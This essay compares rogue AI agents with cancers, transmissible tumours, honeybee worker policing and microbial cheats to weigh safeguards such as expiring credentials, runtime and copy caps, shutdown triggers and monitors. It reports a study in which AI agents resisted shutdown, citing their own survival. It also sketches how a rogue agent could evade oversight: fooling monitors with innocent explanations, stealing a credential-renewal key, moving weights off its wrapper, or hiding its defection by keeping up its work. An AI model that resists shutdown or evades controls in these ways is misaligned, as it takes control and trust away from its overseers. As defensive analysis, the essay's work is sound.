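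Selection of this kind requires the survivors to have descendants. Switching off one misbehaving AI instance doesn't make the others stealthier. But if a developer discarded every agent that a monitor caught and based the next generation on those that passed, any agents that misbehave without triggering the monitor would become more common, even if none of them planned it.

Cancer cells also cooperate with one another. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes a mouse lung cancer with two cell types that could spread to other organs together, but not alone. In bowel cancer, drug-resistant cells can release substances that protect nearby drug-sensitive cells. Cells that use these shared benefits without contributing can spread within a tumour, and may even drive it to extinction. A group of rogue AI agents might be vulnerable to such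 free-riding if each had its own goal, but less so if they were copies with the same goal.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

If nothing else stops a cancer, it normally dies with its host. A few cancers have got past this limit by spreading to new hosts. Tasmanian devils pass on a facial tumour when they bite each other, and nearly all of these tumours descend from the cells of one devil that died decades ago. Dogs spread another cancer mainly through mating, and its lineage is thousands of years old. Softshell clams have a leukaemia-like cancer whose cells apparently travel through seawater. Aktipis and colleagues report that it affects up to 95% of the clams in some populations in autumn, compared with about 10% during the rest of the year.

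These lineages needed a route between hosts and a way to survive in a new body, which would normally reject foreign tissue. Devil tumour cells, for example, display very few MHC molecules. The facial tumour has killed most of the devils in many parts of Tasmania, whereas dogs usually survive their transmissible tumour. Transmissible cancer is not known to have wiped out any species, but an extinction long ago would probably have left no evidence of its cause.

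### What the comparison implies for AI

People who compare rogue AI with cancer draw opposite conclusions. Pessimists point out that animals still die of cancer after hundreds of millions of years of evolving defences against it. They expect any large population of machines that can build more machines to eventually produce one that multiplies unnoticed. Optimists reply that the living world is full of animals and plants, not free-living tumours. They argue that cells with limits on their growth formed bodies that could do far more than any rogue cell. Others often counter that cancers die out because they exhaust their hosts, not because normal cells stop them.

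The rejoinder is right about many advanced tumours but wrong about early ones, which neighbouring cells and immune cells do remove. A larger gap in the optimists' argument is that bodies became good at suppressing cancer because there were so many of them. Those with poor defences died young, and the descendants of the others replaced them. However, Schreiber doubts that the immune system evolved to fight cancer at all, since the disease mostly strikes after people have had their children.

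Whether this helps with AI depends on what we count as the body. If the body is human civilisation, there is only one, and nothing would replace it if its defences failed. If it is a single company or data centre, society could lose one and learn from the loss, provided that a rogue AI could not move on to the next. A rogue AI that can copy itself between networks is therefore more like the contagious tumour of Tasmanian devils than an ordinary cancer.

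The biologist Paul Rainey treats transmissible cancers as parts of an organism that became independent lineages, according to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026). He asks under what conditions humans and AI might do the reverse and combine into a new kind of evolutionary individual, but he does not predict that they will.

### Immune systems for AI agents

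*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes six layers of defence for AI agents, modelled on the immune system. The lowest layer verifies the identity of the hardware and software. The next three isolate risky operations, apply fast fixed rules, and adapt to new attacks. The top two check the messages between agents and share successful defences, which the paper calls vaccines. The design is a blueprint, and the researchers have not yet tested it under realistic attacks.

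Their design takes false alarms seriously. Before the system adopts a vaccine, it tries the vaccine on a collection of harmless actions and calculates an *autoimmunity rate*:

autoimmunity rate = harmless actions blocked / all harmless actions tested.

It rejects the vaccine if the rate exceeds a limit, typically between 1% and 5%. Suppose a company's agents take a million harmless actions a day and ten harmful ones. Even at a 1% rate, a vaccine that caught all ten would also block 10,000 harmless actions, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. The people who review the alarms might soon stop paying attention.

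An immune response to a tumour can do more harm than the tumour itself. Swann and Smyth describe patients whose immune response to a cancer also attacks nerve cells in the cerebellum, the part of the brain that controls movement, because the two kinds of cell share a protein. Most of these patients die, and their symptoms sometimes appear years before doctors find the tumour. In an AI system, a similar overreaction might shut down thousands of useful agents to stop one that was doing little damage.

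Small experiments show the same trade-off. In *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness*, Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki (2025) deliberately corrupted some of the data used to train a program that reads handwritten digits. A very aggressive filter quarantined all the corrupted data but made the program perform worse.

Other papers use the analogy for different faults. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), "autoimmunity" means that one agent invents a fact and a second agent treats it as an outside observation, then builds on it. The paper proposes labelling agents' writing separately from their tools' output and giving the tool output more weight. *AgentAntibody* (2026) addresses prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It argues that defences confined to a single task miss actions that fit the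 user's goal but break an unstated rule, and it tries to learn those rules from many tasks.

### What could mark a rogue instance?

T cells find a tumour by how it differs from healthy tissue. Some bowel cancers have faulty DNA repair and so accumulate many abnormal proteins. Swann and Smyth note that these tumours often contain many immune cells, and that patients tend to do better when T cells have moved into the tumour. A rogue AI instance with the same weights as its peers has no such mutation, so comparing its weights file with theirs would not reveal it. Shen and colleagues propose hardware checks that would confirm that nobody had altered the agent's program or configuration, but they acknowledge that these checks do not directly defend against attacks on its reasoning.

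If the rogue instance differs instead in its instructions, its memory or what it has read, defenders have an advantage that doctors lack. A cancer cell passes its mutations to its descendants, but a fresh copy of the weights would not inherit the instance's memory. The defector would have to copy the memory too, and defenders could search for it or erase it.

They could also look at what the instance does. Shen and colleagues suggest measuring the share of an agent's tool uses that it had permission for, with more weight on sensitive ones. Suppose an agent makes 98 permitted requests, weighted 1 each, and two forbidden ones, weighted 50 each. Its unweighted score would be 98%, but its weighted score would be 98/198, or about 49%. An agent that did harm using only its permitted access would still score 100%. Cancer cells stop doing their job, but an agent might keep doing its own if it could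 foresee that stopping would attract attention.

Another test would be to give a second instance the same task without the first one's memory and compare their actions. A large difference would suggest that something in the memory had changed the first instance's behaviour. But if the fault is in the weights, both instances may act in the same harmful way, and comparing them would not reveal the fault.

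## Can limits built into every unit hold, in cells and in AI?

Neighbouring cells and the immune system restrain a defector from outside, but every cell also has built-in limits. It can kill itself, stop dividing for good, or run out of divisions. Developers can give AI instances similar limits, such as passwords that expire or a maximum running time. These limits can work even if no other unit notices the defector, as long as the defector cannot disable them.

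### Apoptosis

A damaged cell can take itself apart in an orderly way, which biologists call *apoptosis*. This often depends on a protein called p53, which cells make from the TP53 gene. Healthy cells make p53 all the time but keep very little of it, because another protein, MDM2, marks it for destruction. According to *Therapy-Induced Senescence (TIS) and SASP* (Lee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a break in both strands of the DNA activates an enzyme called ATM, which activates a second enzyme, Chk2. The resulting chemical changes to p53 stop MDM2 from binding to it, so p53 builds up.

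A brief signal may only pause division while the cell repairs its DNA. If the damage is severe or lasting, p53 can switch on genes that start cell death, including those for the proteins Bax and Apaf-1, according to *The interplay between DNA damage response and mitochondrial dysfunction in radiotherapy*. Bax makes holes in the mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the cell's energy, and a protein called cytochrome c leaks out. Cytochrome c and Apaf-1 together activate enzymes called caspases, which cut up the cell's other proteins. Nearby cells then absorb the remains.

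Many kinds of damage trigger p53. Bazanov (2026), in *The p53 Super-Hub Architecture*, counts 276 proteins in p53's interaction network, compared with 70 for one caspase. This arrangement lets a cell combine several weak signals and ignore trivial ones, but one broken gene can disable the response to all these signals. *p53 mutation-associated prognosis across cancer types* found mutations in TP53, the gene for p53, in about 42% of cases across 33 cancer types. Bazanov puts the share at over half of human cancers.

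A cell can also lose the use of p53 while the gene is intact. Aktipis and colleagues report that in the leukaemia-like cancer of clams, the cells make too much of another protein, which traps p53 outside the nucleus and inactivates it.

### Senescence

A damaged cell may permanently stop dividing but stay alive and active, a state called *senescence*. Lee and colleagues explain that p53 usually starts this arrest by switching on a gene called p21, while a separate pathway involving the protein p16 maintains it. *Insights from In Vivo Studies of Cellular Senescence* notes that researchers have not settled whether the arrest is always permanent in living tissue.

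Senescence prevents a damaged cell from starting a tumour. In the short term, senescent cells also help wounds heal and attract the immune cells that remove senescent cells. But they release inflammatory chemicals and enzymes that break down surrounding tissue, and as they accumulate with age they contribute to diseases such as hardened arteries. Those that remain after cancer treatment can prompt other cells to invade. Breast and lung cancer patients whose remaining tumour tissue contained senescent cells tended to relapse sooner.

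A limit on copying does not make a defector harmless, because even a few senescent cells, which no longer divide, can do a lot of harm. *Cellular senescence and the skeleton* describes an experiment in which researchers transplanted senescent cells into the abdomens of young mice. As few as 500,000, or 0.01% to 0.03% of all the cells in a mouse, weakened the animals' grip. The transplanted cells stayed in the abdomen, but cells in distant fat and muscle also began to show signs of senescence.

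### The Hayflick limit

In the early 1960s Leonard Hayflick and Paul Moorhead found that normal human cells in a dish eventually stop dividing, typically after 40 to 60 doublings. This *Hayflick limit* exists because of *telomeres*, stretches of repeated DNA that protect the ends of chromosomes. A cell cannot copy the very end of a chromosome, so its telomeres get a little shorter with each division. When they are too short, the cell responds as it would to broken DNA, and the protein p53 starts senescence, a permanent stop to division.

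If no cells died, a limit of fifty doublings would still let one cell grow into about 10¹⁵ cells, more than 30 times as many as a human body contains. But many tumour cells do die, so a tumour may use up far more divisions than its size suggests.

Every cell has the gene for *telomerase*, an enzyme that lengthens telomeres, but most adult cells keep it switched off. About 85% to 90% of human cancers get past the limit by switching it back on, and many of the rest lengthen their telomeres in another way. Larger rodent species suppress telomerase more strongly, which suggests that the limit protects against cancer.

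These three safeguards all depend partly on the protein p53. Short telomeres cause senescence largely through p53, which also triggers apoptosis, so losing it weakens all three.

### Why independence matters

Suppose an animal has a million cells at risk, and each safeguard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given cell during the animal's life. If the failures are independent, the chance that three safeguards all fail in a given cell is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. The chance that this happens in at least one cell is about 0.1%. The last column of the table adds a shared fault, which has a 1 in 10 million chance per cell of disabling every safeguard at once.

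| Number of safeguards | Risk to the animal if failures are independent | Risk with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 2 | 63% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 1 in a million | 10% |

Adding a fourth independent safeguard cuts the risk a thousandfold, but it makes almost no difference when a shared fault can disable all the safeguards at once, even though that fault is 10,000 times rarer than the failure of any one safeguard.

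Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, applies the same reasoning to real animals with the formula

*p* = *C*(*ukT*)ᴹ,

where *p* is the lifetime risk of one type of cancer, *C* is the number of stem cells at risk, *u* is the mutation rate, *k* is the number of divisions a year, *T* is the time in years, and *M* is the number of mutations that a cell needs to become cancerous. The product *ukT* plays the part of the 1 in 1,000 above.

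Elephants probably descend from an animal about the size of a 3 kg rock hyrax. Nunney estimates that elephants would need *M* to rise by about 3.6 to keep their risk of bowel cancer as low as the hyrax's. That is roughly two extra tumour-suppressing genes, because a cell inherits two copies of each gene and has to lose both. Lowering the mutation rate instead would require a rate 36 times lower for bowel cancer and more than 200 times lower for liver cancer. Adding safeguards looks much easier than perfecting the existing ones, provided the new ones can fail separately.

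### Do elephants have extra safeguards?

Elephants get less cancer than their size would suggest, a well-known example of Peto's paradox. In *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants*, Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues (2015) used records of 644 elephant deaths in captivity to estimate that about 5% of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11% to 25% of people. They also found that African elephants have 19 TP53 genes in addition to the usual one.

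The researchers exposed white blood cells to radiation and measured how many more died than in untreated samples. The difference was 14.6% for elephant cells, 7.2% for cells from healthy people and 2.7% for cells from people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, who have one working copy of TP53 instead of two and a lifetime cancer risk of over 90%. The elephant cells had no more DNA damage than the human ones, so they seem to have self-destructed more readily. However, the elephant result comes from one animal, tested three times.

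Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, tested whether the extra genes were responsible. Silencing these genes in elephant cells weakened the p53 response to damage. Adding one to mouse cells greatly strengthened the response but increased cell death only modestly.

Nunney doubts that the genes spread because they prevented cancer. The first copy had already lost the code for more than half of the p53 protein before it began to multiply, and 14 of the 19 copies now match at most 88 of the protein's 390 building blocks. Their sequences show no convincing sign that natural selection preserved them, and their number grew at about the rate expected from chance duplication. Forest elephants kept accumulating copies even as they evolved to be smaller. Nunney accepts that one or a few copies may help, but thinks they could do so only by making the original TP53 more effective.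 If so, a cell that lost the original would also lose any benefit from the 19 copies.

Preston, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria*, found evidence against that last point. They deleted TP53 from human bone cancer cells, then made the cells produce the protein from one of the elephant's extra genes, the same one that Sulak and colleagues had put into mouse cells. The protein travelled to the mitochondria, bound to Bax and activated the caspases, and the cells died. So this gene can work without the original, although its protein was less deadly than full-length p53. It is unclear whether elephant cells ever make enough of the protein to do the same.

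The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to how much protection elephants have. That protection may come more from other changes. *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions* found signs of natural selection in 496 elephant genes, and *Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses* suggests that elephant cells are also good at pausing to repair DNA damage.

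### Permission to keep running

Computer scientists borrowed the idea of apoptosis long before today's AI agents. In the 2000s Roy Sterritt and Mike Hinchey developed *apoptotic computing*, partly for a NASA concept for a swarm of about a thousand small spacecraft to explore the asteroid belt. Under their principle of death by default, an agent would destroy itself unless it kept receiving a signal to stay alive, so nobody would have to reach a lost or faulty agent to stop it.

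Expiring credentials apply this principle to an agent's access. A *credential* is a digital key that proves a program may use a service, such as a database or a cloud computer. Cloud platforms already issue credentials that last for minutes or hours. If an agent's credential lasts 15 minutes and a separate server has to renew it, defenders can end the agent's access within 15 minutes by refusing the next renewal, even if nobody knows where the agent is running.

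An agent whose credentials expire can keep running, and it loses access only to services that check them. An agent that stole the renewal server's secret key could issue itself credentials indefinitely, much as a cancer cell with telomerase keeps restoring its telomeres. An attacker could also use expiry to shut down all the well-behaved agents by blocking their renewals.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of design fiction in the form of a technical standard from 2035, describes AI agents with the opposite default, which is to keep running. They run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and no single owner can switch off. When an agent's owner dies, the agent carries on with nobody to answer for it. The owner can no longer carry out a plan to switch it off, but an expiry date enforced by the network would still work.

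### Time, computing power and copies

The *host*, the machine and system software that run an instance, can stop it after a set time or amount of computation. This is routine for ordinary programs. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many computers, can set a deadline for a job and cap how many copies run at once.

A time limit on each instance achieves little if the instance can start a successor and pass on its notes. Cells can't get around their limit this way, because daughter cells inherit their parent's shortened telomeres. The equivalent for AI would be to count the computer time of an instance and all its successors against one shared limit. With a limit of 1,000 hours, an agent could run one instance for 1,000 hours or 1,000 instances for one hour each.

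Telomeres limit the number of generations of cell division, but a limit on generations would be much weaker for AI. One cell can produce at most 1,024 cells in ten generations. If each AI instance could start 100 others, the third generation alone would contain a million. A useful cap would have to count all running instances, which requires a register. It would miss copies on computers outside the register and would not limit recruitment.

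### Shutting down when something looks wrong

The closest counterpart to apoptosis is a rule that ends an instance when its behaviour looks abnormal, for example when it tries to read passwords its task does not require. It is safer for the host to carry out this rule than to rely on the instance to end itself, because AI agents sometimes resist shutdown or removal. *SurvAIval* (2026) found that the reasons they give include their own survival, their task and the people who depend on them.

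The host could also freeze a suspicious instance, which would preserve its memory for investigators. But another agent could use the instance's credentials if they still worked, so the frozen instance might endanger the system as senescent cells endanger the tissue around them. The host should cancel the credentials when it freezes the instance.

Making a trigger more sensitive can do harm. *A phylogenetic review of cancer resistance highlights evolutionary solutions to Peto's Paradox* (Nery, Rennó and colleagues, 2022) describes mice with extra p53 that was always switched on, which were better protected from cancer but aged faster. Mice whose extra copies were under normal control did not age faster. In AI, an oversensitive trigger would likewise remove useful instances.

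### Inside the model or outside it

A cell cannot easily discard its safeguards. They are part of the DNA it needs to live, and it cannot control which parts of that DNA change.

Most limits on AI agents are instead in the *wrapper*, the software around a model that gives it instructions, connects it to tools and tracks how long it runs. Anyone who has the weights can load them on another computer without the wrapper, which removes the timer, the cap on copies and the shutdown rule all at once. Adding a fifth limit to the same wrapper would not fix this fault, which the limits in the table share.

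Developers can also train a model to stop when its allotted time or permission ends. That tendency is in the weights, so every copy has it, as every cell has TP53. But anyone who has the weights can train it away. Researchers have repeatedly removed safety training from openly available models with a small amount of further training. A flaw in the original training would also affect every instance from the start, whereas a TP53 mutation usually begins in one cell.

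A limit that the host enforces doesn't depend on the model's tendencies. It fails in other ways, such as when an instance gains control of the host or moves to a different one. Because the causes of failure differ, combining a trained limit with a host-enforced one protects better than using two of the same kind. If the trained limit failed once in 100 cases, the host's limit failed once in 1,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail once in 100,000 cases.

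That figure is probably too optimistic for a defector. If faulty training made the instance defect, the same training may well have failed to make it stop on request. The only protection left would then be the host, with its 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. An agent that can plan could also look for a fault in the host and exploit it.

Encryption could tie a host's limits more closely to the model. If only approved chips could decrypt the weights, a thief who copied the file could not run it elsewhere. This would work until someone extracted one decrypted copy. A cancer usually dies with the body it grew in, but people or AI agents could keep copying a decrypted file as long as anyone had it.

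## How do insect colonies and microbes keep cheats in check?

Worker honeybees can lay eggs, but scents from the queen and the young bees keep the ovaries of nearly all workers inactive, much as built-in limits stop most cells from dividing. A few workers lay eggs anyway, and other workers eat those eggs, a behavior biologists call *worker policing*.

### Why workers eat each other's eggs

In bees, ants and wasps, an unfertilised egg develops into a male. Worker honeybees cannot mate, so in most subspecies they can have sons but not daughters. Whether a worker gains by tolerating other workers' sons depends on *relatedness*, which here means the chance that another bee has inherited the same copy of any given gene of hers. A worker passes on half her genes, so her relatedness to a son is 0.5. Her relatedness to a brother, a son of the queen, is 0.25, because there is a one in two chance that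 she got the gene from her mother rather than her father, and a one in two chance that the queen also passed it to the brother.

Her relatedness to other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen mated with. Ratnieks, Monnin and Foster (2001), in *Inclusive fitness theory*, put it at 0.375 for the son of a full sister and 0.125 for the son of a half-sister, who has a different father. If *n* males fathered equal numbers of workers, the average over all these nephews is

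0.125 + 0.25/*n*.

A worker's average relatedness to her nephews, the sons of other workers, falls as the queen mates with more males. It is 0.375 with one father, 0.25 with two and 0.15 with ten. Her relatedness to her brothers, the queen's sons, is always 0.25, so she does better to raise nephews when there is one father and brothers when there are ten. With two fathers, neither is better. *Worker policing in the honeybee* (Ratnieks and Visscher, 1989) reports that honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males. Every worker is still more closely related to her own sons than to her nephews or brothers, so the same bee can gain both by laying eggs and by eating her sisters' eggs.

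Ratnieks and Visscher tested the prediction by giving colonies male eggs from queens and from workers. The bees discriminated strongly against the workers' eggs. Visscher's *Reproductive conflict in honey bees* (1996) cites that work for the estimate that fewer than one worker-laid egg in 100 develops. According to *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014), bees in egg-transfer experiments killed about 98% of worker-laid eggs, but also about 50% of queen-laid ones.

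Policing would harm the colony badly if it destroyed half the queen's eggs, but experimenters got that figure after moving the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. In the 2014 study, researchers left the queen's eggs where she had laid them. Over two of the three days before hatching, workers removed 9.6% of the eggs in male cells and 4.1% of those in worker cells. Within three days, the queen replaced 85% of the eggs lost from male cells and 61% of those lost from worker cells, so the lasting loss was under 2% in both.

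Visscher also measured how much cheating occurs in ordinary colonies. He identified the mothers of nearly 2,000 eggs using an enzyme that differed between the queen and most of her workers. Only about one worker in 10,000 lays eggs, but he estimated that these workers lay about 7% of all male eggs. Yet only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son. When he put worker-laid eggs into the hives, about 2.6% of those remaining disappeared each minute, so half were gone in 27 minutes and about 96% in two hours. Each inspection can be unreliable if inspections continue at that rate.

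### Do fewer workers cheat where policing is better?

Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers would lay eggs if nobody policed them. A worker who lays gains sons but does no work, so the colony raises fewer of her other relatives. In a large colony, these effects balance when the share of workers that lay is

(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*),

where *r* is the average relatedness among workers. That gives 14% if the queen mated once (*r* = 0.75) and 54% if she mated ten times (*r* = 0.3).

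In honeybee colonies with a queen, the actual share of workers that lay eggs is 0.01% to 0.1%. Ratnieks and Wenseleers put it at about 40% in colonies that have lost their queen, where policing normally stops. *Anarchy in the UK* (Châline, Ratnieks and Burke, 2002) quotes a lower range for workers with active ovaries in such colonies, 5% to 24%. Even 5% is at least 50 times the normal share of layers. But policing may not explain the whole difference, because a queenless colony has also lost the queen's scents.

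A comparison between species avoids that problem. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee. In colonies with a queen, fewer workers laid eggs in the species where policing killed a larger share of worker-laid eggs. *When Resistance Is Useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) explains how policing could have this effect. If a worker's eggs rarely survive, she passes on more copies of her genes by helping the colony. Natural selection produces this change over many generations, so workers don't have to foresee what will happen to their eggs.

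If kinship alone kept cheats in check, colonies of closer relatives would have fewer of them. Wenseleers and Ratnieks found this pattern in queenless colonies, but in colonies with a queen, species with more closely related workers had more egg-laying workers. Policing apparently mattered more than relatedness. However, ten species are a small sample, and they may differ in other ways.

Biologists disagree about why policing evolved. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that across 90 species, workers' sons made up 0.14% of males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. But *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, a study of 50 species, found no such effect and argues that researchers have neglected the cost of cheating to the colony. European hornets police even though their queens usually mate once.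 Châline (2004), in *Reproductive conflict in the honey bee*, describes policing in an ant whose workers are clones, and so equally related to everyone's offspring. In another ant, workers police eggs only once the colony is large, although their relatedness stays the same. In these species, workers probably benefit from policing because it makes the colony work better.

Workers also have to reach a cheat in time. In most bees, workers decide whether a female larva becomes a queen by controlling its food. *Melipona* stingless bees instead seal each larva into a cell with enough food to become either a queen or a worker. Up to 20% of the females become queens, far more than the colony can use, and the workers kill the surplus queens when they emerge. The colony survives, but it has wasted the food and lost potential workers.

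### Anarchistic bees

In roughly one honeybee colony in 1,000 to 10,000, many workers' sons survive even though the queen is healthy. Researchers call these colonies *anarchistic*. Châline and colleagues studied one from Widnes in England, where a novice beekeeper had noticed young bees in a part of the hive that the queen could not enter. Genetic tests showed that workers had mothered at least 95 of the 96 males sampled from that part, and that at least 19 different workers had laid the eggs.

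Oldroyd and Ratnieks (2000), in *Evolution of worker sterility in honey-bees*, found that eggs laid by workers from anarchistic colonies survived much better than other worker-laid eggs, and in some trials as well as the queen's. Workers from these colonies were also less selective about which eggs they removed. The cheats may be imitating the chemicals that mark the queen's eggs. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control in social wasps* reports that anarchistic workers lay eggs with high levels of queen-like chemicals.

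Châline suggests that anarchy is rare because a worker needs two separate abilities. She must activate her ovaries despite the queen's scents and lay eggs that other workers accept. Without the second, she wastes effort on eggs that the others soon eat. Anarchy also harms the colony. In lines bred for it, workers' sons made up as much as 80% of the young, and the colonies soon failed because males occupied cells needed for new workers.

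Most anarchistic honeybee workers can have only sons, which neither work nor lay eggs, so one cheat cannot found a growing line of egg-layers inside the hive. An exception is a subspecies from the far south of South Africa, whose workers can found such a line.

### The Cape honeybee clone

Cape honeybee workers can produce daughters without mating, because two nuclei in the egg fuse in place of fertilisation. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that this happens in more than 99% of the eggs that reproducing Cape workers lay, compared with under 1% in most honeybees. The daughters are nearly copies of their mother and can reproduce in the same way.

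In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape bees north into the range of another subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*. Cape workers began to enter *scutellata* colonies and reproduce there. Martin, Beekman, Wossler and colleagues (2002) report in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* that all the parasites in the north descend from one worker. Neumann and Pirk (2019) estimate in *Increased response to sequential infections* that her clone now covers about 275,000 square kilometres and that the invasion has destroyed thousands of colonies a year.

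A parasite begins to lay eggs while the host queen is still present, and the host workers raise the parasite's daughters. The queen eventually disappears. The parasites lay eggs instead of doing the colony's work, so the colony dwindles and dies, but by then some parasites may have moved to another colony.

Several weaknesses let the clone through:

- Beekman, Wossler and colleagues (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honey bee workers are not given differential treatment by African guards*, found that the guards at the hive entrance did not single out the parasites.
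- Wossler (2002), in *Pheromone mimicry by Apis mellifera capensis social parasites*, describes how the parasites imitate the queen's scents. Martin and colleagues found that their eggs also escape policing.
- The hosts' policing had gaps. Neumann, Pirk and Hepburn, in *Spatial differences in worker policing facilitate social parasitism of Cape honeybee workers*, found that it was not always effective and was weaker away from the queen, where a parasite can lay with less risk.

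Cloning probably made these weaknesses much more damaging, because the founder passed nearly her whole rare combination of traits to every daughter. Sexual reproduction tends to break up such combinations. Before 1990, distance had protected the northern colonies from a parasite they could not control.

Host colonies have some defence against the clone. Neumann and Pirk put young workers from the clone into four small hives, along with ordinary Cape workers and harmless workers from another host colony. After ten days they removed the survivors, and 36 hours later they repeated the test with new bees. The clone's average daily losses doubled, from 19.7% to 39.4%. Parasites need about six and a half days to start laying, so faster removal leaves few that survive long enough to lay. Losses among the harmless bees also rose, from 13.8% to 21.3%, although this may have been due to chance.

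### Microbes that destroy the group they depend on

Microbes can cheat by using what their neighbours make. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority turn into tough spores, while the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Cheats make few spores on their own, but in a group with non-cheats they make more than their share. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* notes that in laboratory experiments such cheats have spread quickly, and some populations have then crashed or gone extinct.

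*Putting theory to the test* describes a similar collapse in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that releases enzymes to digest protein outside its cells. Researchers added mutants that contributed no enzymes to four populations of normal bacteria. The mutants could not grow on protein by themselves, but they outgrew the normal cells when mixed with them. Three populations collapsed completely, and the fourth survived at a very low density. Such cheats do best while they are rare, but nothing stopped them from spreading further once they were common.

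Cooperation can sometimes re-evolve after cheats cause a population to collapse. In 2006, Gregory Velicer's group reported that a single mutation had turned a *Myxococcus* cheat into a strain that could make spores on its own again. The new strain outcompeted both the cheat and the original cooperator. Such recoveries may be unusual. Granato and Kümmerli (2017), in *The path to re-evolve cooperation is constrained in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, let partial cheats evolve for about 200 generations in conditions that should have favoured cooperation. None of the 720 clones they tested had fully recovered it.

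### Relatedness and the scale of competition

*Pseudomonas* also releases molecules called *siderophores*, which bind iron so that cells can absorb it. Any cell with the right receptor can use them, even if it makes none itself. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* cites experiments by Griffin and colleagues in which siderophore production evolved when the bacteria in a group were closely related, so that the benefits went mainly to other producers.

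Griffin and colleagues also varied the *scale of competition*, meaning whether bacteria competed mostly with their own group or with other groups. Suppose a tube of producers grows to 900 million cells and a tube of cheats to 100 million. If an experimenter pools the tubes and starts the next round from the mixture, 90% of the founders will be producers. If each tube instead contributes the same number of founders, only 50% will be producers, so their better growth gives them no advantage. In the real experiment, making competition more local reduced siderophore production and made relatedness matter less. By the same logic, a developer who keeps the best-performing AI teams would favour cooperation, whereas one who ranks each agent against its own teammates might favour cheats.

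Relatedness may matter less outside the laboratory. O'Brien, Hesse and colleagues (2018), in *No effect of intraspecific relatedness on public goods cooperation in a complex community*, point out that different species of bacteria can share the same siderophores. When they do, keeping relatives together does less to reserve the benefits for those relatives. In the paper's experiment, relatedness had no effect on cooperation.

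### Spatial structure, recognition and punishment

Outside a test tube, microbes often live among their relatives because a dividing cell leaves its descendants nearby. This *spatial structure* protects cooperators without any policing, since a cheat soon has mostly other cheats for neighbours and runs out of cooperators to exploit. Stirring removes the protection by mixing cheats and cooperators together again.

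*Kin recognition* can work even when unrelated cells mix, because cells help others that carry a particular marker or attack those that don't. *Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution* describes wild *Myxococcus* as a fine patchwork of strains that fight when they meet. The fighting can do harm even when no strain cheats. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) paired nine strains that all made spores well on their own. Most mixtures made fewer spores than expected, and some died out.

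Bacteria can exclude cheats without attacking them if using a shared molecule requires a matching receptor. *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron* (Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2017) reports that wild *Pseudomonas* make different types of one siderophore, a molecule that collects iron, and that a cheat without the matching receptor cannot use it. But many cheats had genes for several receptors. In another bacterium, *Burkholderia cenocepacia*, mutants that cannot make the main siderophore cannot exploit it either. *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation* (Sathe, Mathew and colleagues, 2019) traces this to a link between the genes for making the siderophore and those for taking it up. A cheat cannot get past this kind of defence by forging a signal, because when it loses the ability to contribute it also loses the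 ability to benefit.

*Punishment* harms a cheat in a way that makes further cheating less likely. When a worker of the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* tries to overthrow the breeding female, other workers hold her down by her limbs, sometimes for days, and she loses her rank. Soybean plants cut off resources to root nodules whose bacteria fail to supply nitrogen. Honeybees, by contrast, destroy eggs laid by workers but usually leave the layer alone, so she can try again. They need only recognise the egg, whereas punishment requires identifying the offender.

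### Would AI monitors make good police?

Policing lasts when the police gain from it, lose little by it, and have a cue that cheats cannot forge. In a Cape honey bee colony, workers are as closely related to worker-laid eggs as to the queen's, so they have less to gain from policing. Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002) therefore expected weak policing or none, and in *A non-policing honey bee colony* they reported a colony that did not police.

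An AI instance that watches other instances has no relatives to favour and may lose nothing if one of them defects. The clonal ants suggest that identical units can police one another, but those ants all depend on the same colony. A monitor's developer would have to give it a motive, and could do so by training it to report violations and rewarding reports that people later confirm. Rewarding the number of reports would encourage false alarms, and rewarding the monitor for the watched agents' finished work would encourage it to overlook their violations.

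A reliable cue may be harder to provide. A monitor that reads an agent's explanations can be fooled like a bee smelling a Cape worker's egg, because a capable rogue agent can write whatever an innocent one would. If the monitor and the agent have the same weights, the agent may be able to predict what the monitor will accept by considering what it would accept itself.

Common wasps may have a better kind of cue. One hormone appears to control both a worker's fertility and the queen-like marks on her eggs, so a worker that forged the marks might also smell fertile and provoke an attack. For AI, a comparable cue would be a record that an agent cannot avoid creating when it acts. The company that runs the computers could log every file opened and every message sent, and keep the log where agents cannot edit it. The log would reveal forbidden actions, but it would not show why an agent took a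 permitted action.

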